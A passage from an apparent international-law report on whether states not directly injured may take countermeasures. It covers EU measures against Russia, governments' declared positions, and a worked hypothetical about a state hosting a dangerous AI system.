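Russia closed its airspace to the airlines of 36 countries on 28 February 2022, and later let its airlines re-register hundreds of leased foreign aircraft in Russia. It has also seized foreign companies' assets in Russia or forced their sale. In September 2025 President Putin signed a decree to speed up such sales, and the Council cited the decree as one reason for the transfer ban.

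The Bank of Russia began a case against Euroclear in Moscow on the day the Council adopted the ban, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission expects Moscow to test robustness of EU sanctions*. The Moscow court awarded the bank €200 billion in May 2026 and has since rejected Euroclear's appeal, according to Коммерсантъ's *Суд отклонил жалобу Euroclear на взыскание €200 млрд по иску ЦБ* (22 October 2026). The regulation forbids EU courts to recognise or enforce such a judgment. Russia could still try to collect from Euroclear's property in Russia or in countries willing to enforce the judgment.

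The Bank of Russia has also sued the Council at the EU's General Court, in case T-150/26. Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026) explains that the bank wants the regulation annulled for breach of the EU treaties or procedural rules. In October the court allowed 12 member states, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief to join the case, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026).

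T should follow this case, but it may not settle the question. The court could annul the ban because the Council should have acted unanimously, or uphold it as economic policy, without discussing immunity or countermeasures. It would have to rule on countermeasures only if it found that the ban would otherwise breach customary international law.

A newer case concerns a Council regulation of July 2026 that allows the Union to prohibit Russian parties from seeking recognition of Russian judgments. Герцен reports in *ЦБ оспорил в суде ЕС ограничения на признание решений российских судов* that the Bank of Russia calls this interference in its case against Euroclear and a disproportionate restriction of its rights. Герцен also reports that Belgium's Council of State annulled the Treasury's refusal to release assets of BCS Bank, a private Russian bank. That decision was based on an unlawful delegation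 of powers and has no bearing on central bank immunity.

### Another year without confiscation

The proposal to use the assets came up again in 2026 and again made little progress. In August a senior official said that member states did not want to reopen the matter (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU*). Within days, EU foreign ministers revived the proposal in a letter, while accepting that no member state should carry undue financial risk (Blackburn, 2026, *EU foreign ministers renew prospect of Russian asset seizure*). Belgium meanwhile directed Ukraine towards the following year's European loan (Zoria, 2026, *Belgium points Ukraine to next year’s European loan*).

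By September the Commission was considering moving about €200 billion of the assets out of Belgium's control and into a separate entity, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in The Insider's *EU renews work on plan to use frozen €200 billion* (2026). But in October the Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, told parliament he was certain that the Commission would not propose a new operation with the assets. By then the Commission was looking for a further €70 billion for Ukraine without using them, according to Абрамович, in *«Вогнемет» від бельгійського прем’єра*. On 3 December the Russian newspaper *Izvestia* reported that the Dutch foreign ministry had acknowledged a lack of progress (Фенин, 2026, in *Вести счеты*). The assets remain frozen and their profits go to Ukraine. The EU has not taken the principal but has kept the option of using it.

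The record only partly supports the argument H would make, that this restraint shows governments believe third-party countermeasures are limited to temporary measures. Belgium feared that it would bear the losses and that other countries would not share the risk, and a government that holds back to avoid losses does not necessarily believe the law forbids it to act. EPRS observed in 2025 that, without a clear precedent or an undisputed legal basis, political and financial calculations would be decisive.

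Even so, the Commission designed a loan that left Russia's claim intact, and the loan's supporters defended it as reversible. Governments would have had less need for such a complicated plan if they had thought they could simply keep the money. Lawyers on both sides thus seem to regard reversibility as a serious constraint, though they disagree about how much it allows.

### How much the episode adds

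The airspace closures are the clearest new examples of countermeasures by uninjured states, but only where the state broke an air services agreement that had no exception for the situation. The asset freeze would carry much more weight, but only if immunity covers executive orders. The tariffs add little because governments relied on the GATT exception. Export controls and the exclusion of Russian banks from the SWIFT payment messaging network also add little because they were mostly retorsion.

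Collective self-defence could also explain some of these measures. Ukraine was under armed attack and asked for help, and scholars such as Thouvenin and Matthias Goldmann rely on self-defence to justify the freeze. Governments have generally spoken of self-defence only in connection with military support. The December 2025 summit text, for example, mentions it when discussing Ukraine's military needs but cites Article 122 for the freeze. Still, self-defence is a possible explanation for the measures over Ukraine, which it was not for those over apartheid or Kosovo.

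The Union adopted the most important European measures as an organisation, but Article 54 covers only states. This problem is less serious here than for the Arab League's suspension of Syria. The International Law Commission's conclusions on custom say that an organisation's practice can contribute to a customary rule in certain cases, and the commentary gives the example of an organisation exercising powers that its members have transferred to it. The member states also voted for the measures and enforce them. But T should not count the Union's decision once for the Union and again for each of its 27 members, as if they had decided independently.

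If T suspends H's landing rights, it can now cite the airspace closures against Russia alongside older precedents, and it can restore the flights the day H complies. If T froze H's reserves, it would face every argument about immunity.

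## Do states accept the practice as law?

Some governments have broken treaties to put pressure on a state that had not injured them. This practice can become customary law only if states also accept it as law, but most governments that impose sanctions describe them as foreign policy. T's adviser should therefore look first at what governments have said about the law, and then at how much their conduct can prove where they have said nothing.

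Most of the recent legal statements come from papers and speeches on how international law applies to cyber operations. Delerue's *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace* counts 33 states that had published such a position by June 2025, of which only 11 commented on countermeasures by non-injured states. T cannot treat the silence of the other 22 as acceptance, because they were stating general positions and had no particular countermeasure to react to.

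### Two rights under one name

When governments talk about "collective countermeasures", they may mean either of two rights. The first would let a non-injured state act because the host state broke a duty owed to all states, or to all parties to a treaty. The second would let a non-injured state act because the injured state asked for help, even if the host state owed the duty to the injured state alone.

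The right to act on request became prominent in May 2019, when Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, told a cyber conference that Estonia was "furthering the position" that uninjured states may use countermeasures to support the victim of a cyber operation. Estonia had been a victim itself in 2007, when floods of internet traffic disrupted its government, financial and media websites for three weeks, and it blamed Russia. The attacks were probably not serious enough to justify collective self-defence, so Estonia's allies had no obvious legal basis for a joint response beyond retorsion. Delerue suggests that lawyers who wanted to fill this gap borrowed arguments from the commentary to Article 54, which concerns duties protecting a collective interest, and that governments have confused the two rights since.

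A non-injured state needs to distinguish support for countermeasures over duties owed to all states from support for countermeasures over duties owed to a single state. The host state probably owed the victim state alone the duty to prevent the attack on its payment network, so a government that supports only the first kind of countermeasure has not endorsed action by a non-injured state in this case.

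### Declared positions

The positions below come from Delerue, Chatham House and the Dutch government. In the last column, "no" means the government worded its statement on countermeasures generally, although every document except the Dutch one is about cyber operations.

| State | Date | Position on countermeasures by non-injured states | Limited to cyber? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | May 2019, July 2021 | Proposed a right to support the victim, then treated it as existing law | Yes in 2019, no in 2021 |
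| Poland | December 2022 | Accepts them in the general interest, particularly for breaches of peremptory norms | No |
| Ireland | July 2023 | Accepts them in limited circumstances, particularly for breaches of peremptory norms | No |
| Costa Rica | July 2023 | Accepts them for breaches of duties owed to all states, or at the injured state's request | No |
| Austria | April 2024 | Accepts them for breaches of duties owed to all states, especially if the injured state has asked for help | No |
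| Netherlands | April 2024 | Accepts them for breaches of any duty that protects a collective interest | No |
| Colombia | February 2025 | Accepts them for breaches of duties owed to all states | Yes |
| France | September 2019, repeated in 2021 | Rejects them | No |
| Canada | April 2022 | Finds too little practice and *opinio juris* so far | Yes |
| New Zealand | December 2020, revised June 2025 | In 2020, open to them at the victim's request in limited circumstances | Yes |
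| United Kingdom | May 2022 | Invites states to consider how the law could accommodate a victim's call for help | Yes |
| Denmark | July 2023 | Considers the question unsettled but is open to some joint responses | No |

Seven governments, five from the European Union and two from Latin America, clearly support some form of the right. *Third-Party Countermeasures: Making Custom Out of Ambiguous Practice?* (Hofer 2025) adds Italy, but Delerue does not list Italy among the states whose cyber positions address the question. An Italian regional court has called the EU's measures against Russia "real countermeasures", which is some evidence of Italy's view, though weaker than a statement by its government.

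States are still publishing and revising their positions. Thailand, South Korea and New Zealand published positions on cyber law in mid-2025, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*. MFAT's *New Zealand's updated position statement on The Application of International Law* (2025) lists collective countermeasures as one of three revised subjects, so T's adviser should not rely on the 2020 wording that Delerue and others quote.

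The scope of each statement matters as much as the number of supporters. Poland and Ireland emphasise peremptory norms, though neither rules out other duties, and no rule about AI is close to being peremptory. Austria is a supporter but warns, in a passage CCDCOE reproduces, that cyber activities "would rarely breach" a duty owed to all states. It gives a state-run online campaign inciting genocide as an example of one that might. For the attack on V's payment network, T could rely only on the statements of Estonia, Costa Rica and perhaps Ireland. Ireland mentions states that lack the technology to respond alone but does not clearly separate the two rights.

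### The Netherlands changes its mind

The most useful statement in support of countermeasures by non-injured states is the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Kabinetsreactie op het CAVV advies ‘Rechtsgevolgen van een ernstige schending’* (2024), a letter to parliament dated 11 April 2024. In 2011 the Dutch government had called it uncertain whether international law allowed countermeasures in the general interest. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it asked its advisory committee on international law (CAVV) to examine the consequences of serious breaches of peremptory norms. The committee's *Legal consequences of a serious breach of a peremptory norm* (2022) concluded that non-injured states may take countermeasures, and the government's letter endorsed that conclusion.

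The government went further than its advisers by taking the view that the right of non-injured states to take countermeasures depends on whether the duty breached protects a collective interest, not on how weighty the duty is. It mentions pollution of the high seas and access to outer space alongside aggression, and relies on proportionality to keep responses to lesser breaches modest. On this view, if T could show that H owed all states a duty to control a dangerous AI system, it would not also have to show that the duty was peremptory.

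The Netherlands also promised to say so openly whenever it takes such a countermeasure, and it cited an example from February 2023, when it announced the closure of Russia's trade office in Amsterdam as a countermeasure for serious violations of humanitarian law in Ukraine. Few governments have used the term so plainly. The announcement is strong evidence of legal belief but weaker evidence of practice, because closing the office was only retorsion unless some agreement entitled Russia to keep it.

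In the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Kabinetsreactie op het CAVV advies ‘Confiscatie van eigendommen van vreemde staten’* (2025), the government accepted that immunity protects the Russian central bank's assets, so confiscating them would need a justification. It told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that confiscation was legally tenable as a countermeasure under certain conditions. Most governments avoid this kind of claim because it admits that the measure would otherwise be unlawful. But the Netherlands was discussing a measure it had not taken, against assets that other countries hold.

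In its March 2025 letter, the Dutch government also conceded that the right lacks universal support, even within the EU. It therefore suggested a second argument, that Russia's aggression had specially affected the EU and its members by causing them economic, political and military damage. That would make them injured states. The United States has made a similar claim for itself. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Kabinetsreactie CAVV advies nr. 51* (January 2026), the government accepted its advisers' view that a serious breach of a peremptory norm does not by itself remove state immunity, and referred parliament back to its 2025 position on confiscation.

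### France, Canada and the cautious governments

France wrote in 2019 that "[c]ollective countermeasures are not authorised", and that it therefore could not take them when a state infringed another state's rights. This could refer only to duties owed to a single state, but Chatham House reports that France drew no such distinction in a later statement. France has also denied that the EU's sanctions are countermeasures by non-injured states. This considerably weakens the European practice as evidence of *opinio juris*, because France's vote for the sanctions against Russia can hardly show belief in a right that France says does not exist.

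Canada's objection is narrower and could change. It said only that it did not "to date" see enough practice or *opinio juris* for "collective cyber countermeasures", and Hofer finds it unclear whether Canada doubts the right in general. In the same year, Canada passed the law that lets it confiscate Russian state property, and treating a confiscation as a countermeasure would be one of the few ways to justify it.

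Denmark's statement is ambiguous. It describes cases where a state suffers a breach of a duty owed to the whole international community and asks other states to join in countermeasures. Denmark may require both the breach of such a duty and the request, or it may consider either one sufficient. The British statement does not mention countermeasures. EU members could not easily have settled these differences among themselves, and their common declaration on cyberspace of November 2024 takes no position on countermeasures by non-injured states.

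### Objections from Russia, China, Iran and Brazil

According to Chatham House, many states, including Russia, China, Iran and Brazil, have continued to object to countermeasures by non-injured states, even for serious breaches of duties owed to all states.

Objections to countermeasures by non-injured states vary in strength. China flatly opposed the 2000 draft but has more recently said that states disagree about whether such measures are lawful. In 2017, a Chinese representative also urged states not to introduce countermeasures into cyberspace. Jackson and Paddeu list Russia and Algeria among the states that consider the law unsettled. Brazil raised a broader doubt in 2021, when it questioned whether the International Law Commission's rules on countermeasures as a whole reflected existing custom.

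If H is China, it can therefore say that it has never accepted the right that T claims. The United States, the other country with leading AI developers, could say much the same, because it has preferred to argue that it is an injured state.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly regularly adopts resolutions against "unilateral coercive measures", a term that covers most sanctions the United Nations has not authorised. Developing countries provide most of the votes in favour. In resolution 58/198, adopted in December 2003, the Assembly called for an end to coercive economic measures against developing countries if UN bodies had not authorised the measures or if they were inconsistent with the Charter's principles. The United States voted against it and the EU abstained.

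H could cite these votes to show that much of the world rejects measures like T's. That is a good argument against general acceptance, but it does not prove that such measures are prohibited. Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and these do not distinguish retorsion from countermeasures. A government may vote for them because it dislikes all economic pressure, including an embargo that breaks no duty. Where a resolution condemns only measures contrary to international law, it does not settle which measures those are.

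Sanctioning governments' explanations support T less than their votes do. As Hofer records, the United States told an Assembly committee in 2021 that such a resolution challenged states' "sovereign right" to determine their economic relations. A state that uses a sovereign right needs no excuse, so this is an argument for retorsion. The EU said it abstained in 2003 because sanctions should respect international law, including the sanctioning state's contractual obligations. Taken literally, that leaves little room for countermeasures, which suspend such obligations. The EU could reply that a justified countermeasure does respect international law, but it did not make that argument at the time.

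### Can conduct prove legal belief?

Few governments have claimed a right to take third-party countermeasures, so the case that customary law allows them depends on whether lawyers may infer legal belief from what governments do. Christian Tams assumes that states act on a legal conviction unless something indicates otherwise. Dawidowicz argues that governments have in substance relied on third-party countermeasures, even without using the term, because they explained their measures as responses to breaches of duties owed to all states. Neither finds evidence that these governments thought they were breaking the law or acting only on moral or political grounds.

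Some of the best cases contain such evidence. Notably, the American administration warned Congress about the South African flight ban, and the British government gave moral and political grounds for banning Yugoslav flights.

Hofer objects to using the same conduct to prove both the practice and the legal belief behind it, because the second element of custom then has no function. The International Law Commission rejected this method in its 2018 conclusions on custom, where Conclusion 3(2) requires each element "to be separately ascertained". Hofer accepts that legal belief may need little separate proof when practice is uniform and has only one plausible explanation. But sanctions have several plausible explanations. They may be retorsion (unfriendly but lawful acts), a use of a treaty exception or simply a breach, and the conduct looks the same in each case.

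The International Court of Justice has decided cases that support each side. In *Nicaragua*, it considered whether custom now allowed states to intervene in support of an opposition movement whose cause seemed worthy. It found that the United States had justified its interventions with "statements of international policy" and had not asserted a rule of law, so the interventions could not help to create a new right. Hofer sees the same problem when governments defend sanctions as a way to uphold international norms.

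Dawidowicz partly answers this, because a government that cites the target's breach of international law is giving a kind of legal reason. But citing the breach shows only that the government thinks it may use its economic power to enforce the law. It could believe that and still think it must keep its own treaties. T needs evidence that states also believe a breach by H allows T to suspend an obligation.

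*Nicaragua v. Colombia*, a 2023 judgment about the continental shelf, is the better precedent for inferring *opinio juris* from state practice. The Court drew that inference even though considerations other than legal obligation may have partly motivated the practice. But that practice was widespread, uniform and long-standing, while Western governments impose most sanctions and apply them unevenly.

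Hofer also draws on the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases, in which Denmark and the Netherlands argued that West Germany had accepted the rules of a treaty by its conduct. The Court asked why West Germany had not simply ratified the treaty if that was so. Similarly, Hofer asks why governments whose sanctions are supposed to prove that this right exists did not support it when the Commission drafted it in 2000. The comparison has some force, but the United Kingdom and the United States objected to a detailed chapter on countermeasures as a whole, so their opposition does not show exactly what they thought of this right.

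Chatham House takes a middle position that seems sensible. Legal belief can be inferred if a government first identified the target's breach and demanded that it stop, or if nothing suggests that the government saw its measure as retorsion, a treaty exception or an unlawful act. But if a government wrongly believes that freezing a central bank's assets breaks no duty, it has not claimed a right to take countermeasures. Where the evidence is inconclusive, nobody should presume a new rule that takes rights away from other states.

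On this test, Canada's suspension of Soviet fishing rights is much stronger evidence of legal belief than the British flight ban, because the British government accepted that its agreement still applied.

### Why governments avoid the label

Defenders of the right reply that the absence of the word "countermeasure" proves little, because governments seldom use it even when they are injured and entitled to take one. Jackson and Paddeu suggest that the practice is hard to see because allies may cooperate in secret, many of their joint measures break no duty, and a government may not recognise a breach. Chatham House adds that governments sometimes keep their legal grounds to themselves so that they can choose among them in court.

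It is harder to explain why governments have not used the argument in court. When Iran sued the United States over sanctions at the International Court of Justice, the United States relied on a security exception in the two countries' 1955 treaty. In the *Rosneft* case, the EU relied on a similar exception in a different agreement. Outside court, the United States and several other countries cited a fundamental change of circumstances as their reason for suspending a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe.

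The EU's judges had a direct opportunity to address the question in *Venezuela v. Council*. Venezuela had challenged EU sanctions imposed over its government's treatment of the opposition and of human rights. The General Court dismissed the challenge in 2023. Hofer notes that the court treated the sanctions as an instrument of the EU's own foreign policy and did not engage with the international debate. T cannot cite the judgment as support for third-party countermeasures. H could cite it to argue that European sanctions express policy, though the court's choice of the simplest ground does not show that it rejected the others.

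Russia's complaint to the International Civil Aviation Organization, that the European airspace closures discriminate against its aircraft in breach of the Chicago Convention, may provide a clearer test. If EU members defend the closures as third-party countermeasures, they will supply some of the missing legal claims. Hofer found in 2025 that they had not yet done so. For now, the support for T consists of the research paper by the EU's diplomatic service and a later Council recital about peremptory norms, which Chatham House reads as implying some acceptance of the idea.

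### Selective enforcement and a blocked Security Council

Many smaller and non-Western states fear that the right would let powerful governments decide for themselves who has broken the law and whom to punish. They can point to the uneven use of sanctions. Hofer observes that the governments that most often use sanctions acted quickly against Russia but have held back from sanctioning Israel over the war in Gaza.

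Several states have also made clear that they can condemn a breach without supporting sanctions. Brazil, Bolivia and Kenya urged caution about sanctions in February 2022, and Bangladesh later told the General Assembly that neither sanctions nor countermeasures "can bring good to any nation". China, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia reportedly worried that confiscating Russia's reserves would set a precedent. Critics of sanctions are not always consistent. Malaysia, which reportedly does not recognise unilateral sanctions, has banned Israeli-flagged ships from its ports, though this was probably retorsion.

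The main reply to critics is that serious breaches would otherwise go unanswered whenever a veto blocks the Security Council. Other states may use force in collective self-defence only after an armed attack, and retorsion may be too weak. The Dutch government relies on this argument. It would prefer a UN body to establish that a breach has occurred, but it insists that states must be able to decide for themselves so that deadlock at the UN does not prevent them from acting. This position avoids paralysis but allows the unilateral judgements that critics fear.

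Small states disagree about countermeasures by non-injured states. Botswana and Tanzania saw them as a tool for powerful states, while Estonia and Costa Rica see them as a way for weak states to get help. Both views are plausible, as the case of AI shows. A small state harmed by an AI system hosted in a powerful country might have no effective response without allies. But few governments could risk putting serious economic pressure on the United States or China, so they would probably take countermeasures more readily against a minor host state with a badly supervised data centre.

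A blocked Security Council gives states a good reason to adopt the rule, but it is not evidence that they have adopted it. A general custom would also need the acceptance of the states that worry about abuse.

### Uncertain, or not yet permitted?

Recent writers mostly agree that a right of non-injured states to take countermeasures is not established. Talita Dias, in the Chatham House study *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (2024), finds insufficient practice and *opinio juris* but thinks custom is moving towards accepting countermeasures for breaches of collective duties. Dias rejects a separate right to take them merely because the victim asks. Jackson and Paddeu conclude that, even on a flexible approach to custom, the law remains uncertain at best. Hofer concludes that custom does not yet permit third-party countermeasures. Schmitt and Watts, in the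 earlier *Collective Cyber Countermeasures* (2021), found the matter unsettled, with no clear obstacle to either view.

Oona Hathaway, Maggie Mills and Thomas Poston are more confident. They argue that both elements of custom are present, because governments can express *opinio juris* tacitly. Their argument depends heavily on the inference that Hofer rejects.

Dias's conclusion fits the evidence best. Since 2019 Estonia has moved from proposing the right to asserting it, and the Netherlands from doubting it to supporting it. Poland and Ireland both say that custom has developed since the Commission finished its work in 2001. But seven or eight governments, most of them European, cannot establish a general rule over repeated objections from large states in other regions. The difference between "uncertain" and "not yet permitted" matters less to T than it may seem, because T has to justify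 breaking its own treaty with H.

T's past statements will affect how credible its claim is. The Netherlands could suspend a treaty with H and cite a legal position it announced years earlier. France would first have to explain why it had changed its position.

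## Conditions for acting, helping the injured state instead, and a worked case

In *Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, a joint report by European and Chinese lawyers, Chen, Coco and colleagues (2024) consider it sounder to assume that non-injured states do not yet have a right to take countermeasures. If T relies on this disputed right anyway, it should expect to meet at least the conditions that apply to an injured state, as Chatham House recommends. T must then work out what each condition means for a state that has not been injured.

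### Whose injury sets the limit?

Article 51 requires countermeasures to be commensurate with "the injury suffered", and T has suffered none. If the breach has a main victim, V, then V's injury should set the limit, even if T is richer than V. The Commission's 2000 draft took this approach to measures on V's behalf and would have allowed T to do only what V could have done itself.

Some breaches have no main victim, for example when H endangers its own population or a network that everyone uses. T then has to rely on the other factors in Article 51, the gravity of the breach and the importance of the rights. These factors are harder to quantify, but proportionality has never been only about money. In 1978 an arbitral tribunal accepted American restrictions on French flights that were rather more severe than the French action against an American airline, partly because a question of principle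 was at stake. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube, after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project, was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

Governments disagree about how closely a countermeasure must match the injury. The United States, Ireland and Japan would also consider what it takes to make the wrongdoer comply, so a countermeasure could exceed the original injury if a milder one would fail. Chatham House rejects this view because it could legitimise excessive or punitive measures. T should not rely on it either. If H kept refusing to comply, T could use that refusal to justify almost any measure, and T has no loss of its own that would limit its response.

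T must also consider the people who live in H. T owes its human rights obligations to individuals and other states as well as to H, so H's breach cannot excuse T from them. If T freezes H's reserves, it should let H use them to buy food and medicine.

### Counting the effect of many states

Jackson and Paddeu explain that when two states coordinate but each suspends its own treaty, each is responsible for its own act and needs its own justification. H, however, bears the combined effect. If V's loss justified withholding something worth $2 billion, and twelve states each withheld that much, they would withhold $24 billion from H in total.

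This problem arises when several non-injured states all rely on the same injury. If all twelve states are injured and each matches only its own loss, it does not arise, because H faces no more than the sum of the injuries. The draft of 2000 would have required non-injured states to cooperate because of this problem, but no court seems to have decided how to count the total.

The fairest solution is for V's injury to set a single limit on the combined measures of all the responding states, including V. Otherwise the pressure on H would depend on how many allies V has. But if the total becomes excessive, it may be unclear who is at fault. T's freeze could be proportionate on Monday but part of an excessive response by Friday if five more states join. T should at least count the measures it knows about, and reduce its own if the total grows too large.

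In practice, the states should agree on a ceiling and on each state's share before they act. Retorsion does not count towards the ceiling.

### Who must demand compliance first?

A non-injured state must give notice of its own claim, so T should itself demand that H comply and not rely on V's letter alone. The demand needs no special form. According to Chatham House, even a general condemnation may be enough if it covers the breach, and a state can rely on a collective protest, such as a General Assembly resolution. T, V and the other states could therefore send H a single joint demand. Dawidowicz finds that joint statements have often preceded third-party countermeasures, though he thinks governments made them for practical reasons and not because they felt legally obliged to.

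A spreading AI system may leave only hours to act. Chatham House lists five governments (the United States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Italy and Costa Rica) that seem to think a state may skip the demand in a cyber emergency. Chen and colleagues disagree, because Article 52 excuses urgent measures only from the requirements to give notice and offer negotiations. T should follow the stricter view, since it can make the demand in one short message and act soon afterwards.

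Urgency is a stronger reason to skip advance notice for the freeze than for the flight ban. If H learns that a freeze is coming, it can move its reserves abroad within hours, so T may need to freeze them first and give notice immediately afterwards. H cannot move its landing rights, so T has no comparable reason to suspend them without notice.

The Chinese members of the group behind the report go further and argue that, even in urgent cases, a state should first try to settle the dispute by some available means, such as negotiation. They were not speaking for their government, but T should prepare for this argument if H is China.

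### V's request or refusal

V's request cannot give T a right to take countermeasures if H owed its duty to V alone. Jackson and Paddeu explain why with a comparison like this one: a builder breaks a contract with one customer, who then asks a second customer to stop paying the builder. The second customer still owes the money, because the builder has broken no promise to them. Chatham House agrees that V cannot delegate its right, since this would encroach on H's rights against T.

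Supporters of a right to act on request often compare it to collective self-defence, in which states may use force to help a victim that asks them to. Jackson and Paddeu reply that all states already have a legal interest in the ban on the use of force, so the victim's request limits a right its allies already have rather than creating one.

One historical case appears to help T. After the *Corfu Channel* case, Albania did not pay the damages the Court had awarded to the United Kingdom. The United Kingdom, the United States and France controlled some Albanian gold that Germany had looted from Rome, and they agreed, subject to conditions, to put it towards the debt. The legal scholar Michael Akehurst called this a clear case of reprisals by third states. Jackson and Paddeu consider it a weak precedent because a court had already established the debt, and because the British argument relied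 on every state's interest in seeing the Court's judgments carried out. Both reasons depend on a court judgment, and V has none against H.

If H owed its duty to all states and V is the main victim, T should still ask V to request countermeasures in writing. James Crawford, quoted by Jackson and Paddeu, justified this condition on the ground that outsiders should not interfere if the main parties want to settle their dispute another way. It is unclear whether customary law now requires a request, but a letter from V would meet any such requirement.

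V may also refuse, perhaps because it has reached a settlement or fears retaliation. T should then drop any countermeasure meant to win compensation for V, because it can claim that compensation only in V's interest. But V cannot release H from a duty owed to everyone else, so if the system still threatens other countries, T can reasonably keep demanding that H shut it down. Under the draft of 2000, T could have taken countermeasures without V's request only if the breach was gross or systematic, which is a sensible limit for T to adopt.

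When the victims are H's own people, no other government can make the request for them, so the condition cannot apply.

### How serious and how well established must the breach be?

Even the governments that support countermeasures by non-injured states have not agreed on how serious the breach must be. T should assume that a minor breach is not enough, since nearly all the precedents concern invasion, apartheid or violent repression.

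How clearly T can prove the breach matters just as much. Crawford worried about fairness to the accused state, whose responsibility "may be merely asserted, not demonstrated" when other states act against it (quoted in Dawidowicz). In 2005 the Institut de Droit International, a private association of international lawyers, proposed that non-injured states should take countermeasures only if there was "widespread acknowledgment within the international community" of the breach.

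Dawidowicz accepts that this generally describes what states have done, but not that the law requires it. He argues that any state with a legal interest may demand an end to the breach on its own, so its right to enforce that demand should not depend on whether other states agree. He is probably right about the existing law, but T should try to meet the Institut's condition anyway. H can deny that its regulators knew about the danger or could have stopped the system, so T should publish its technical evidence and the dates of its warnings to H. T should also ask governments that do not plan to join the freeze to say publicly whether they agree that H has broken its duty.

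Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, who preceded Crawford as special rapporteur, proposed a more formal check. The General Assembly or the Security Council would first make a political finding, and the International Court of Justice would then decide whether a serious breach had occurred. Governments and members of the Commission rejected the plan as inconsistent with the UN Charter and too slow. The delay would be worse with AI, because a system that spreads within hours would have done its damage long before the Court ruled.

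### When the Security Council takes up the matter

T does not have to suspend its countermeasures merely because the Security Council has begun to discuss the crisis. The duty to suspend in Article 52 concerns disputes before courts and tribunals, and the Council is a political body.

Some governments wanted a stricter rule. Cameroon feared that countermeasures taken alongside the Security Council's own measures would create overlapping systems and weaken the United Nations. But Dawidowicz notes that states acted against Argentina, Iraq, Burundi, Yugoslavia and Sudan while the Council was dealing with those situations, and that they kept their measures against Syria after the Council acted in September 2013. Not all of these measures were clearly countermeasures, but they show that states did not feel obliged to leave everything to the Council.

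T's legal position depends more on what the Council decides than on whether it is involved. If the Council only condemns H, that position stays the same, although the condemnation helps to establish the breach. If it orders a freeze of H's reserves, T must freeze them and no longer needs the law of countermeasures to justify doing so. If it orders states to lift their measures, T must comply, because obligations under the Charter prevail over other treaty obligations. Either order is unlikely if H, or a state protecting T, has a veto.

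### Helping V with its own countermeasures

T can avoid most of these difficulties by helping V to take countermeasures. T's main legal concern is then Article 16 of the 2001 Articles, under which a state is responsible for helping another state to commit a wrongful act if the helper knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful if the helper committed it. Chatham House adds that the help must contribute significantly to the act.

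If V's countermeasure meets the usual conditions, it is not a wrongful act, so T has no wrong to assist. Jackson and Paddeu find this argument plausible but not conclusive. They note that many governments merely tolerate countermeasures, and that V's right comes from its own connection to the injury. They borrow an example from the legal philosopher Douglas Husak, in which a mother diverts a runaway train from her daughter and kills two other children. Even if the law allows a mother to put her own child first, it need not allow strangers to help her. Similarly, the law could permit V's countermeasure without permitting T to help.

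The comparison is not very close, because the two children in Husak's example are innocent, while a countermeasure targets the state that broke the law. Canada has expressly said that states may assist an injured state that asks for help, and Denmark seems to agree. But there are few public examples of such assistance, and Chen and colleagues warn that even helping another state build up its cyber capabilities can make the helper responsible.

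T's risk depends on the kind of help it gives:

- **Money.** Suppose V suspends an investment treaty with H, and T lends V money to cover its losses. If T owes H no similar duty, Article 16 does not apply to T even if V's suspension turns out to be unlawful. This is probably the safest kind of help.
- **Information.** T could tell V where the system's servers are so that V can disable them remotely. Chatham House argues that such direct action can be a countermeasure, although Article 49 speaks of inducing the other state to comply. But T must also respect H's sovereignty, so it could be responsible under Article 16 if V's operation is unlawful. T also must not pass on information that it has promised H to keep secret.
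- **Staff.** If T's engineers help to carry out the operation, T may be acting jointly with V and need its own justification. T could instead place them under V's exclusive control, which would make their conduct legally V's alone. But states rarely give up that much control, and Jackson and Paddeu doubt that the target would accept the distinction.
- **T's own sanctions.** If T blocks H's goods in breach of a trade agreement, V's right does not excuse T, even if T calls the measure support for V.

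T should check V's plans before it helps. On Chatham House's reading of Article 16, T is responsible if it knows with near certainty that V's measure fails the conditions for countermeasures, or if it deliberately ignores the evidence. T should therefore ask V for its demand to H, its proportionality assessment and a written assurance about how it will use the help. T should stop helping if V continues the measure after H complies.

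The main drawback is that V may have little to withhold. A small country usually holds few of a large country's assets, and its airports may not matter much to H's airlines. T's help can make V's countermeasures more effective, but V's injury still limits how far they may go.

### A worked case

Assume H ignored precise warnings and could have shut the system down, so it has failed to exercise due diligence. T wants to suspend its air services treaty with H at once, although the treaty requires twelve months' notice. T is also considering freezing $40 billion that H's central bank keeps in T. Eleven other states each plan to freeze the same amount, which would bring the total to $480 billion.

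In case A, the system causes $2 billion of damage in V and none elsewhere. In case B, it spreads through networks worldwide, H refuses to act, and losses reach, say, $200 billion. Case C has the same facts as case B, but H and T are also parties to a treaty that limits such systems.

| Question | A: damage in V alone | B: worldwide spread | C: worldwide spread, with a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is T injured? | No | Yes, if the system has seriously harmed T; otherwise probably not | Yes, if H broke a promise of mutual restraint |
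| Did H owe the duty to all states? | Probably not | Plausibly, because the system endangers shared networks | Plausibly under custom; H also owed the treaty duty to the other parties |
| Does the flight ban need the disputed right? | Yes | Only if T is not injured | Not if T is injured |
| Does the freeze need it? | Only if immunity covers government orders | Only if T is not injured and immunity covers government orders | Not if T is injured |
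| Are the measures proportionate? | The flight ban might be; the joint freeze is not | The flight ban probably is; the joint freeze might be if states introduce it in stages | T has its strongest case, but the combined effect still matters |

**Case A.** T should not suspend the air services treaty. Since H owed its duty to V alone, T would have to claim a right to act at V's request, which only Estonia, Costa Rica and perhaps Ireland have supported. The freeze would depend on the same claim if immunity covers government orders, but if immunity does not cover them, the freeze is retorsion.

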